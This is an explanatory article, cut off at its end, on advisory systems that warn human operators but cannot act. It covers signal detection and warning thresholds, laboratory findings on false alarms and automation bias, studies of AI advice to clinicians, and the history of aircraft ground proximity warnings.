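# Advisory AI systems that warn human operators but cannot act

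## What a warning-only system is and how its warnings are judged

A warning-only system detects or predicts danger and warns an operator, the person who can act on the warning. It lacks control authority, which is the power to change the state of the aircraft, plant, vehicle or treatment it monitors without a human carrying out the change. A smoke detector is a household example. Workplace examples include the cockpit voice that calls out rising terrain, the label that flashes on a controller's display when two aircraft converge, the alarm list in a refinery control room, and the score that alerts a nurse when a patient may be getting worse. Older systems follow fixed rules written by engineers. Newer ones use models trained on data, and some of the newest are language models that write their warnings in sentences.

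### Where a warning stops

Systems that only warn range from a buzzer to a display that tells a pilot exactly how fast to climb. The usual way to tell them apart comes from the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who in 2000 divided the work that people share with automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, recommending or choosing an action, and acting. A designer can automate each function a little or a lot, independently of the others.

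A bare alarm automates the gathering of information and some of the analysis, but reports only whether something is wrong. A graded alert automates the same two functions but reports more of the analysis, such as an amber light for trouble within a minute and a red one for trouble within seconds, or a stated risk of 40%. A specific recommendation also automates the choice of action. The clearest example is the resolution advisory, a collision avoidance system's instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The pilot then flies the manoeuvre or refuses it.

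All three leave the acting to the operator. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a US National Research Council report by a panel that included Parasuraman and Wickens, gave the acting function only two settings, manual or automated. The panel wanted high levels of automation for gathering and presenting information and for aiding controllers' decisions. Warning-only systems can therefore differ widely in how much of the analysis they automate, and a display that does all of it still qualifies if the operator takes every action. A brake that fires by itself does not qualify, even if it fires only once in ten years.

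A warning-only system cannot prevent anything on its own. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) adopts a definition of control from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and distinguishes it from oversight, which means watching. Its example of oversight is an anomaly detector that alerts people, who can then step in, and it adds that this preventive kind of oversight always needs someone else's control to be effective. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which a mistimed intervention breaks just as a failed sensor does. In a warning-only system, a machine handles part of this loop and a person handles the rest. Even a perfect detector protects nobody if its operator reacts ten seconds too late, so the detector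 and operator should be judged together.

### Why designers withhold control authority

The most common reason for limiting a system to warnings is that nobody has yet shown it to be reliable enough to act. A wrong action may destroy the aircraft, which is worse than distracting the crew with a wrong warning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that permission to act changes the speed, scope and reversibility of what follows and removes a chance for prior review. Manheim and Homewood write that doing without that review requires designers to specify every relevant situation and the limits that apply in it, as they can for a fuel injector pump. Few would claim to have done that for a hospital ward. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets a similar rule for advice, under which people may accept a system's recommendations by default where it has demonstrated reliability,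 but a human must still decide when signals conflict or a case falls outside the system's domain.

Operators also have information that the system lacks. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses the example of a court, where software can propose a sentence based on precedents but the judge has to weigh malice and social influence. Similarly, a plant operator may know that a pressure reading is odd because a crew is working on the valve, and a doctor may know that a patient has declined further treatment.

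Accountability is another reason to leave the decision to a licensed person, who can answer for it. This is the weakest of the reasons because it assumes that the person had a real choice. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society argues in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* that it is inappropriate to hold users accountable for an AI system's performance when they often cannot tell where its limits lie, and it wants developers to carry the liability. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly warns about people taking the blame for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

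The main doubt about warning-only systems is that if operators nearly always do what the system recommends, it has control in practice, even though it cannot act itself.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that computes the probability that a consumer will repay a loan. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had weighed her data, it cited trade secrecy and said that it only supplied information, while its partners made the decisions. The ruling relied on the fact that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, notes. The German court that referred the case also saw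 a risk that nobody would explain the score, because the lender had not computed it and the agency would not have to explain it. The ruling interprets a data protection rule about decisions on individuals, so it does not cover cockpit alarms, but its reasoning applies well to them.

Still, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the operator is checking the advice. Suppose an adviser is right 99 times in 100 and its operator follows it 99 times in 100. The operator may be catching the one bad recommendation, or may be approving everything by default and have rejected one good recommendation by mistake. Telling these apart requires knowing how often the operator departs from the advice when it is wrong, and ordinary operating logs rarely hold enough wrong advice to estimate that. The alternative is to look at the conditions under which the operator decides. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative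 Science* counts approval as real only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds competence and time. Time is the hardest condition to meet, since a pilot with a few seconds to respond can inspect very little. Even an unhurried operator may not judge the advice independently. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that decision support can shift attention, confidence and the sense of responsibility while formal authority stays where it was.

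Some safety proposals for far more capable AI rely on the same split between advising and acting. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity given the data, but a tool then displays the result, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one, and has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. He thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, and that even a very powerful AI would be much safer running as a tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate the probability that statements are true. It would keep no memory between questions, and its training would reward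 it for fitting a fixed body of data, never for the effects of its answers on the world. It is meant to lack both goals and the means of acting, whereas a warning-only system by definition lacks only the means. One planned use is as a guardrail that raises a warning when another AI's proposed action looks too likely to cause harm. If that warning automatically blocks the action, the combined system has control authority again.

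In the best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern says he thinks the arrangement is unstable. The more people trust a tool, the less they check it. The human also slows decisions down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a decision, no improvement to the machine can make the decision more than twice as fast. He cites "advanced chess", in which people played with computer help. Human players at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 increasingly lost games through their own errors, including misclicks. Even Google Maps changes traffic, because thousands of drivers follow its directions. Bengio and colleagues concede that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through its users. The chess example is unusually favorable to Gwern's argument, though, because everything relevant to a game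 is on the board, so the player has none of the private knowledge that the doctor and the plant operator can add. His argument about speed is harder to answer, and it applies most strongly where the danger is seconds away.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, provides the terms for scoring warnings. A hit is a warning about a real danger, and a miss is a real danger without a warning. A false alarm is a warning when the danger it names is absent, and a correct rejection is silence when nothing is wrong.

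The number of hits and false alarms an operator sees depends on how common the danger is and on two properties of the system, its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the system's measurements separate dangerous cases from safe ones. (Doctors use the word differently, to mean the share of dangers caught.) The threshold is the level of estimated risk above which the system warns. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms. Only better sensors or better analysis can increase hits and reduce false alarms at the same time.

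Rare dangers make the arithmetic brutal. Take a danger present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a system that catches 95% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. In a million cases:

| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System warns | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| System is silent | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of 50,900 warnings, 950 are true. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of warnings that are true, is about 1.9%, so an operator would get about 53 false alarms for each real danger. This low share doesn't mean the system is faulty. Safe cases outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1, so false alarms far outnumber true warnings even though the system flags only a small percentage of the safe cases and a large percentage of the dangerous ones.

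In the bottom row of results, by contrast, a danger is present in only 50 of the 949,100 cases where the system is silent, about 1 in 19,000. Operators therefore have good reason to doubt this system's warnings but can mostly trust its silence, so researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system warns, from reliance, which is not acting or checking when it is silent. An operator can be low on one and high on the other, and experiments on how people respond to imperfect warnings measure them separately.

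Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but increases misses. A standard measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the average dangerous case and the average safe one, in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, the system in the table has a d′ of about 3.3, which is good. If the designer keeps d′ fixed and raises the threshold until only 0.1% of safe cases trigger a warning, false alarms fall from 49,950 to 999, and about 37% of warnings are now true. But the system catches only 58% of dangers, and misses rise from 50 to about 420. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does.

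The counts are less reliable than the table makes them look. When a controller heeds a correct warning and turns an aircraft, the log shows a warning followed by no collision, which is also what it shows after a false alarm. Anyone scoring a system from its logs has to judge what would have happened without the warning, so two honest analysts can reach different false alarm rates.

### When a warning is worth giving

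A simple rule fixes the threshold once someone has put values on the outcomes. Let p be the probability of danger in the case at hand. Let B be the benefit of a true warning, compared with staying silent while the danger is real, and C the cost of a false one, compared with staying silent when all is well. With probability p the warning gains B, and with probability 1 − p it loses C. On average it does more good than harm when

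pB − (1 − p)C > 0.

Moving the second term across gives pB > C − pC, and collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C. So the system should warn when

p > C/(B + C).

If a true warning does as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 50%. If it does 99 times as much good, the threshold is 1%, and a well-designed system will often warn about things that do not happen. The 1.9% system in the table is worth using as long as a true warning does more than about 53 times as much good as a false one does harm. That condition seems easy to meet for a mid-air collision, but may not be for a mildly abnormal blood result.

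The rule depends on B, the benefit of a true warning, and C, the harm of a false alarm, and both can vary. B depends on how often operators act on warnings. Suppose a designer sets the threshold at 1%, assuming that operators will act on every true warning, but they act on only half. If the harm of a false alarm is the interruption, which operators suffer whether or not they act, then B is half what the designer assumed and the right threshold is about 2%. C depends on the history of false alarms, because each one may make the operator slower to believe the next warning. Designers who count only the seconds of distraction, and don't include this loss of trust, will set the threshold too low. Operators ignoring half the warnings is a sign that this has happened.

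The rule also covers nuisance alarms, which are correct by the system's own criterion but give the operator no useful information, for instance because the operator is already handling the problem. The benefit B of such a warning is zero, so C/(B + C) equals 1 and no probability of danger justifies the warning. Making the detector more accurate would not prevent these alarms, because the system would still lack information about what the operator already knows.

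Proposals for advanced AI use similar thresholds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal sequel to the Scientist AI proposal, describes a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. The system gives no prediction if releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. This comparison is a sensible refinement because it counts only the risk that the answer adds. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement that training data cannot settle.

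### What a learned model changes

A simple fixed rule, such as "sound the alarm if the temperature passes 90 degrees", doesn't produce a p. Its designers set the trade-off between B and C once, when they chose 90. A learned model can give a probability for each case, so the threshold rule applies directly, even with different thresholds for different wards or runways. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the cases it scores at 2% are dangerous. Data and computing power limit calibration. The safety argument for the Scientist AI predictor does not cover mistakes caused by a shortage of either, and a model working exactly as intended can give a low score to a hazard that its data never recorded.

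Sources disagree on whether operators benefit from seeing the probability. HFES wants AI systems in safety-critical work to display their confidence and the reliability of their sensors, and cites studies in which such displays significantly reduced poor performance. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* reports that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together. A display may well help in one control room and go unread in another, so it is safer to test it on the people who will use it. HFES also recommends such testing, in realistic conditions and with tired or distracted operators in mind.

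Learned models also drift, becoming less accurate as conditions change from those in their training data, such as when a hospital replaces its laboratory equipment or an airport's traffic changes. Fixed rules can become outdated too, but learned models can do so in more ways and with fewer visible signs. Warnings can also become less reliable when the danger becomes rarer, even if the hit and false alarm rates stay the same. If the danger in the table became half as frequent, the share of warnings that were true would fall from 1.9% to 0.9%. Suppliers' updates are another source of drift. HFES notes that a routine software update can dramatically alter how an AI system performs, leaving operators with an outdated understanding of the system, and it recommends new training after every update.

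An operator who doubts a warning from a fixed rule can look up the rule and see which reading triggered it. A learned model may have no comparable rule to look up, and according to HFES even its developers may not know what biases it picked up in training. This weakens the case for keeping a human in charge, which depends on the human catching errors. People also tend to anchor on a recommendation and then look for evidence that bears on it, so their check is not independent of the recommendation. This is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of looking for other evidence.

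The newest complication is warnings written as free text. A language model that reviews a prescription may write that the dose "could be a concern in a patient with reduced kidney function". Someone has to decide whether that is a warning before anyone can count it as a hit or a false alarm, and one message may contain both a sound warning and a spurious one. The sentence also has no probability attached. Bengio and colleagues separate the probability that a statement is true from the probability that a model picks particular words to express it, and ordinary language models are built around the second. Their short-term plan includes a method for turning sentences into statements with probabilities attached. Until something like that works, the threshold of a free-text adviser depends on its training and on instructions such as "mention anything serious", and a small change of wording can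 move it. Free text also makes it easy to go beyond warning to recommending. The same paragraph can report a finding, interpret it and propose a new dose, and its phrasing can make the proposal seem like the obvious next step.

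## Experiments on how people respond to imperfect warnings

To use the threshold rule, a designer has to know how often operators will act on a warning. Most of the evidence on this comes from laboratories, where experimenters can choose how many alarms are false and count every response. In the usual experiment, a participant, nearly always a student, does a demanding tracking task, such as keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, while also doing a monitoring task with the help of an imperfect alarm. Answering or checking an alarm takes attention away from the tracking task, as it would from flying in a cockpit.

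### Alarms that are often false

In 1995, Getty, Swets and colleagues varied a warning's positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are true, and timed people's responses. According to the summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of warnings were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were. Someone who expects three in four alarms to be false has a decent reason to finish another task first, and the delay does harm only when the danger leaves no time for it.

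In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested whether people responded to alarms at all. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

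Matching is a poor strategy if the stakes are the same for every decision and nobody can tell a true alarm from a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every one is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time, because they answer 75% of the true alarms (0.75 × 0.75) and ignore 25% of the false ones (0.25 × 0.25). They also ignore a quarter of the true alarms, leaving those dangers unanswered.

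Manzey and colleagues found that average response rates can hide large differences between people. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while deciding whether each passing container needed rework. The alarm went off for 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. The experimenters varied how many containers were bad so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group, and they told participants the real figures. By the second half, the 10% group was answering about 16% of its alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of theirs. Most participants had settled on answering at least 90% of alarms or ignoring at least 90%, although the averages at the low end look as if people matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. In the three groups where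 half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 people ignored almost all alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered practically every one.

The 16 who ignored almost every alarm were behaving sensibly. Participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so B and C were equal and the cut-off under the threshold rule was 50%. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, which went somewhat better in the groups with poor alarms. This "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn from false alarms to stop responding, therefore resulted partly from the scoring. The stakes are very different for an operator facing a possible gas release, so the percentages should not be applied to a refinery.

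In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data before deciding, although this took time away from another task. With this option, they ignored far fewer alarms. The same was true in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, the experimenters added another task, and people went back to ignoring some alarms. Letting operators check alarms looks like one of the better remedies, as long as they aren't too busy to do it.

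Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) pooled 22 studies of people doing at least two tasks with an imperfect aid. For every 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the share people followed without checking rose by about 7 points and the share they checked fell by about 5, though the checking figure comes from only three articles. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people hunted for threats in images while tracking a target. All 25 people in one group could check their alarms, only 18% of which were true. By the last quarter of the session, 10 of them were checking nearly every alarm, but 6 were dismissing nearly every one without checking.

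Making a warning system more sensitive can reduce the number of dangers operators act on if they respond to a smaller share of its warnings. In a hypothetical example, a system flags 90% of dangers and its operators act on 90% of its warnings, so they act on 81% of dangers (0.90 × 0.90). The designer then lowers the threshold so that the system flags 99% of dangers. This causes more false alarms, and operators now act on only 50% of warnings, or about 50% of dangers (0.99 × 0.50). Out of 1,000 dangers, the system now flags 90 more, but operators act on 315 fewer. The change would have helped only if operators had kept acting on more than about 82% of warnings (0.81 ÷ 0.99).

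The example assumes that operators skip true and false warnings alike. If they can check, they will mostly skip the false ones and lose less. The 50% is also invented, and the experiments cannot supply a real number to replace it. For a detector with a d′ of 3.3 and a danger present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, moving from 90% to 99% detection raises false alarms from about 2% of safe cases to about 17% and lowers the share of warnings that are true from about 4% to 0.6%. Even the least reliable alarm in the Berlin experiments was true 10% of the time. Testing much lower rates would take thousands of uneventful trials to produce a handful of dangers, so there is the least experimental evidence for the range where many real alarms operate.

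### When the aid is silent

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a system that only warns can do harm beyond being a nuisance, by giving people the same events with and without an aid. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, tracking a target while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events that needed a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had warned everyone in the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

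Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aided group in the same experiment did better overall, though people who quote these figures often leave this out. On average, it got 88.7 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.7 for the unaided group. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but lost about 2 on the events where the aid was silent and about 4 on those where it gave wrong instructions, for a net gain of 5. An aid can thus improve the average and still make people much worse at catching what it misses. The average is a fair guide to the aid's value if the dangers it misses are a random sample, but if they are mostly strange ones that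 no designer foresaw, an operator who has stopped looking is a serious loss.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other signs of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This suggests that asking operators how they would handle a doubtful warning is a poor way to predict what they will do.

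The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so excessive trust is unlikely to explain all their errors. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" misdescribes such errors, because several mechanisms produce them and the favoured remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all of these mechanisms. Divided attention is one likely mechanism. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that people monitor automation less well when manual tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it.

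Skitka's group tested the obvious remedies in a second experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they must verify the aid's output, and half saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive. None of these measures, including working in pairs, made a reliable difference. A briefing on the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but it did not help students catch events that the aid missed. Personal accountability may work better. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites experiments in which people who felt personally answerable for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely complying with a procedure did not reduce errors.

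### Whether false alarms and misses do separate damage

Compliance and reliance might decline for different reasons. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, raised this possibility after an experiment in which participants only partly adjusted to how good the warnings were. They kept responding to worthless warnings until the end, and found them hardest to ignore when they were built into the display the participants were reading. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer illustrated the distinction with a cockpit light that warns of carburettor ice, which can stop an engine. False alarms should lower compliance, because the pilot learns to disregard a light that often comes on when there is no ice. Misses should lower reliance, because the pilot has to keep checking for ice if it often forms while the light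 is off.

In a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens, participants flew ten simulated missions while watching gauges for ten system failures. They had no aid, a perfect aid, an aid that added five false alarms, or an aid that missed five failures. According to Schuler, false alarms were associated mainly with worse performance on the gauges, and misses mainly with worse performance on the other tasks. Misses presumably had this effect because people who cannot trust an aid to report every failure have to keep looking away from their main work to check the gauges.

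A year later the same pair, with McCarley, compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses, both right 60% of the time. Misses lowered reliance, as Meyer's account predicts, but false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance. Participants with the false-alarm aid also did worse at tracking than people who had no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a re-analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, put the harm from that aid at more than two standard deviations on two measures, a very large effect. Both aids were extreme, though. The false-alarm aid went off in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong, and the aid that missed failures caught only 20% of them.

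One explanation is that operators notice false alarms but can easily overlook misses. A person who has seen many false alarms may stop trusting the device altogether, even when it is silent. False alarms would then damage trust more than misses do, but they are not necessarily worse overall. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots track a target while watching for traffic conflicts with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The pilots did better on both tasks when the aid made four false alarms for every miss than when the two errors were equally common.

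Schuler's pooled data point weakly in the same direction. People adjusted how often they checked more sharply when the system was silent than when it raised an alarm, perhaps because unreliable silence worried them more, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Meyer's distinction is still a good way to measure behaviour. But the prediction that false alarms affect only how people respond to alarms, and misses only how they respond to silence, fails often enough that a designer who accepts more false alarms should test whether operators still trust the system when it is quiet.

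### The 70% limit

According to a widely quoted rule, an aid that is less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The rule comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon of 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored a comparison +1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, and they gave a few comparisons ±2. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the share of cases the aid got right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

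Scoring by statistical significance is crude, because a tiny effect in a large experiment can count for as much as a huge one in a small experiment. Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with effect sizes, measured as the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. They dropped seven of the 16 original studies, in some cases because there was no proper unaided group to compare with, and added three others, for 34 comparisons in all. Their line was

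d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

where d is the effect of the aid. It crosses zero at about 65%, which looks like a confirmation. But when they resampled the data a million times to see how firm that figure was, the 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%.

All nine comparisons in which the aid made things worse came from two studies by one research group using very similar tasks, the same 2006 and 2007 experiments that Dixon and Wickens ran to test Meyer's distinction. The aid never did harm in the other ten studies, so no crossing point can be calculated from them.

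Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested an alarm just below the supposed 70% limit. They assigned 65 engineering students to a simulated flight task with no alarm or with one that caught 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of failures, and recorded their eye movements. Every group with an alarm detected failures better than the group without one. But the 68.75% group spent more attention on the gauges and did relatively worse on one of its other tasks. These drawbacks seem to grow gradually as the alarm gets less reliable, rather than appear suddenly at 70%. The alarm's only errors were misses, though, so the result may not hold for false alarms.

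A more serious problem with a limit on "reliability" is that when dangers are rare, a system can be right in most cases even if most of its warnings are false. The example system in the first section's table is right 95% of the time, far above any version of the limit, yet only 1.9% of its warnings are true. A system that never warned about anything would score 99.9% on the same cases. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software scored well above the limit when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it correctly ignored, and well below it when they counted none of them. They also found no reliable relation between positive predictive value and the benefit of an aid in these studies. It is reasonable to take the 70% figure as a warning that poor aids can do harm, but it should not be used as a pass mark for any real system.

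### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

Designers can also avoid choosing a single threshold by using a graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm. It lets the operator respond immediately to a near-certain danger and check a doubtful one later. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz compared a four-level alarm, shown on a screen or spoken, with an ordinary two-state one. Their participants tracked a target with a joystick while also monitoring numbers. Schuler reports that the graded alarm helped only when the tracking was difficult. That makes sense, since someone with attention to spare can investigate every alarm. The experiment ran roughly 8,000 trials, but with only six participants.

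Later tests have not provided strong evidence for this. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) gave participants a graded visual alarm to help them pick out possible enemy submarines on a simulated radar display. The alarm changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects.

A simpler alternative is to keep the two-state alarm and tell operators how good it is, though the form of the information seems to matter. Wang and colleagues (2009) told some users of a combat identification aid how often its verdicts were correct, and those users relied on it more appropriately than users who did not know. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave people the hit rate instead and saw no improvement. A hit rate is the chance that a danger will trigger a warning, but an operator who sees a warning needs to know how likely the danger is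 to be real, and most people can't convert one into the other. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to do this for diagnostic tests. The physicians succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts, which for an alarm would read "of 50,900 warnings, 950 are true". Using counts is an easy improvement, though more than half of the answers were still wrong.

Experience with a warning system may outweigh what operators are told about it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave people accurate or misleading statements about an aid that was right 75% of the time, then had them use it for two or four days. The statements made no difference to compliance or reliance. Schuler compared people with and without such information over a session and found that those who had it adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster. If operators learn mostly from experience, telling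 them about an alarm's accuracy is a weak substitute for improving the alarm.

### Advice from AI models

A learned model may be more accurate than the person it advises. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and responding to a warning is such a task.

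Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Apparently, people can tell when to overrule the AI if they know the task well, but otherwise they overrule it in the wrong cases.

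In the pooled experiments, people with AI advice did better on average than unaided people, which supports installing a warning-only system. The comparison with AI alone bears on whether to keep withholding control authority. Where the AI is already the better judge, a human veto tends to lower accuracy, which weakens the accuracy argument for keeping one. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and models have since become the better judge in many more tasks. But a veto may also protect against rare catastrophic errors, which an operator who is worse on most cases may still catch, and few of these experiments contain such an error.

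Stein describes a randomised study in which clinicians across 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects carried over to daily practice, an adviser would do net harm once it was biased in 20% to 28% of cases. A decent model should stay well below that on average, but it could easily exceed it for a kind of patient that its training data barely covered.

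In the same study, explanations meant to help clinicians reject bad recommendations made no statistically significant difference. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points from the baseline with explanations and by 11.3 points without them. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no reliable benefit across their experiments from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence. A model that is biased about a group of patients may also be confident in its biased recommendations. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that most reviews of automation bias cover older decision aids and that research on modern AI at work remains limited.

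People also adjust slowly when an adviser's quality changes. In experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), participants classified underwater vessels with an aid whose accuracy switched between 55% and 95%. They used the aid less after its accuracy fell, but increased their use more gradually after it rose. In a follow-up the next year, participants began by using the aid too little and were slow to correct this. Operators may therefore keep ignoring an adviser for some time after a software update improves it, because of its past performance.

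Asking people to decide before they see the advice is the most promising of the proposed fixes, at least in principle, because it gives them their own view to compare with the machine's. Bad advice can still mislead them. Stein reports that in controlled clinical studies, clinicians abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one after seeing automated guidance in between 6% and 11% of consultations. People who decide first can also still benefit from good advice. In a chest pain trial, doctors gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4 (a model now several generations old) and could then revise. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. Neither result shows how the same people would have done if they had seen the advice first, which is the most important comparison.

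However that comparison comes out, recording a first answer is useful because it shows when the advice changed a decision, and whether for better or worse. An ordinary log of warnings and responses can't show this. A hospital could use such a record to tell whether its doctors are checking the system's advice or merely approving it. The drawback is that somebody has to examine every case before seeing the advice, so the system saves much less work than intended. A pilot with seconds to respond can't record a first answer at all.

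## Ground proximity warnings, and systems that act on the same danger

US airliners have had to carry a terrain warning system since 1974, so there is a long record of how a warning-only system performs in regular use. The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because they are mistaken about their position. Some fighter aircraft now have a system that takes over the controls to avoid the same danger. Comparing the two gives some idea of what designers lose when they let a system warn but not act.

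### From a radio altimeter to a terrain map

According to Grams luftfartsblogg (2016), the engineer Don Bateman developed the first ground proximity warning system in the 1960s with the airline SAS, which had lost an aircraft this way in Turkey in 1960. The Flight Safety Foundation traces the 1974 requirement partly to a crash in the Florida Everglades, where a crew busy with a landing gear problem did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected and the aircraft was descending.

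The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. A computer tracked that height and how fast it was shrinking, known as the closure rate. It compared the two with fixed limits, called envelopes, and sounded a warning when the closure rate was too high for the height. Other envelopes covered sinking after take-off, flying low without the landing gear down, and dropping below the approach path.

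Because the altimeter measured only the height above the ground directly below, warnings came late over steep terrain. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 250 knots, about 420 feet per second, 2,000 feet above a valley floor. If the ground ahead rises one foot in every ten, the gap closes at 42 feet per second and the aircraft hits the slope about 48 seconds after passing over its base. If the ground rises one foot per foot, the aircraft hits it in under five seconds. The altimeter reads a steady 2,000 feet until the slope begins, so no choice of threshold could give the crew more than 48 seconds' warning in the first case or five in the second.

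The system was also prone to false alarms. A normal descent over a ridge can produce the same closure rate as a descent into a mountain, and the altimeter reading doesn't show whether the ground ahead will keep rising or fall away. Tighter warning envelopes would have prevented some of these alarms, but they would also have reduced the already short time pilots had to respond to real danger.

In the 1990s, Honeywell's enhanced version added a stored map of terrain and obstacles and compared it with the aircraft's position, which satellite navigation could supply. Getting the map was the hard part. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman*, the team at one point used First World War maps of Germany, and the breakthrough came from Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved.

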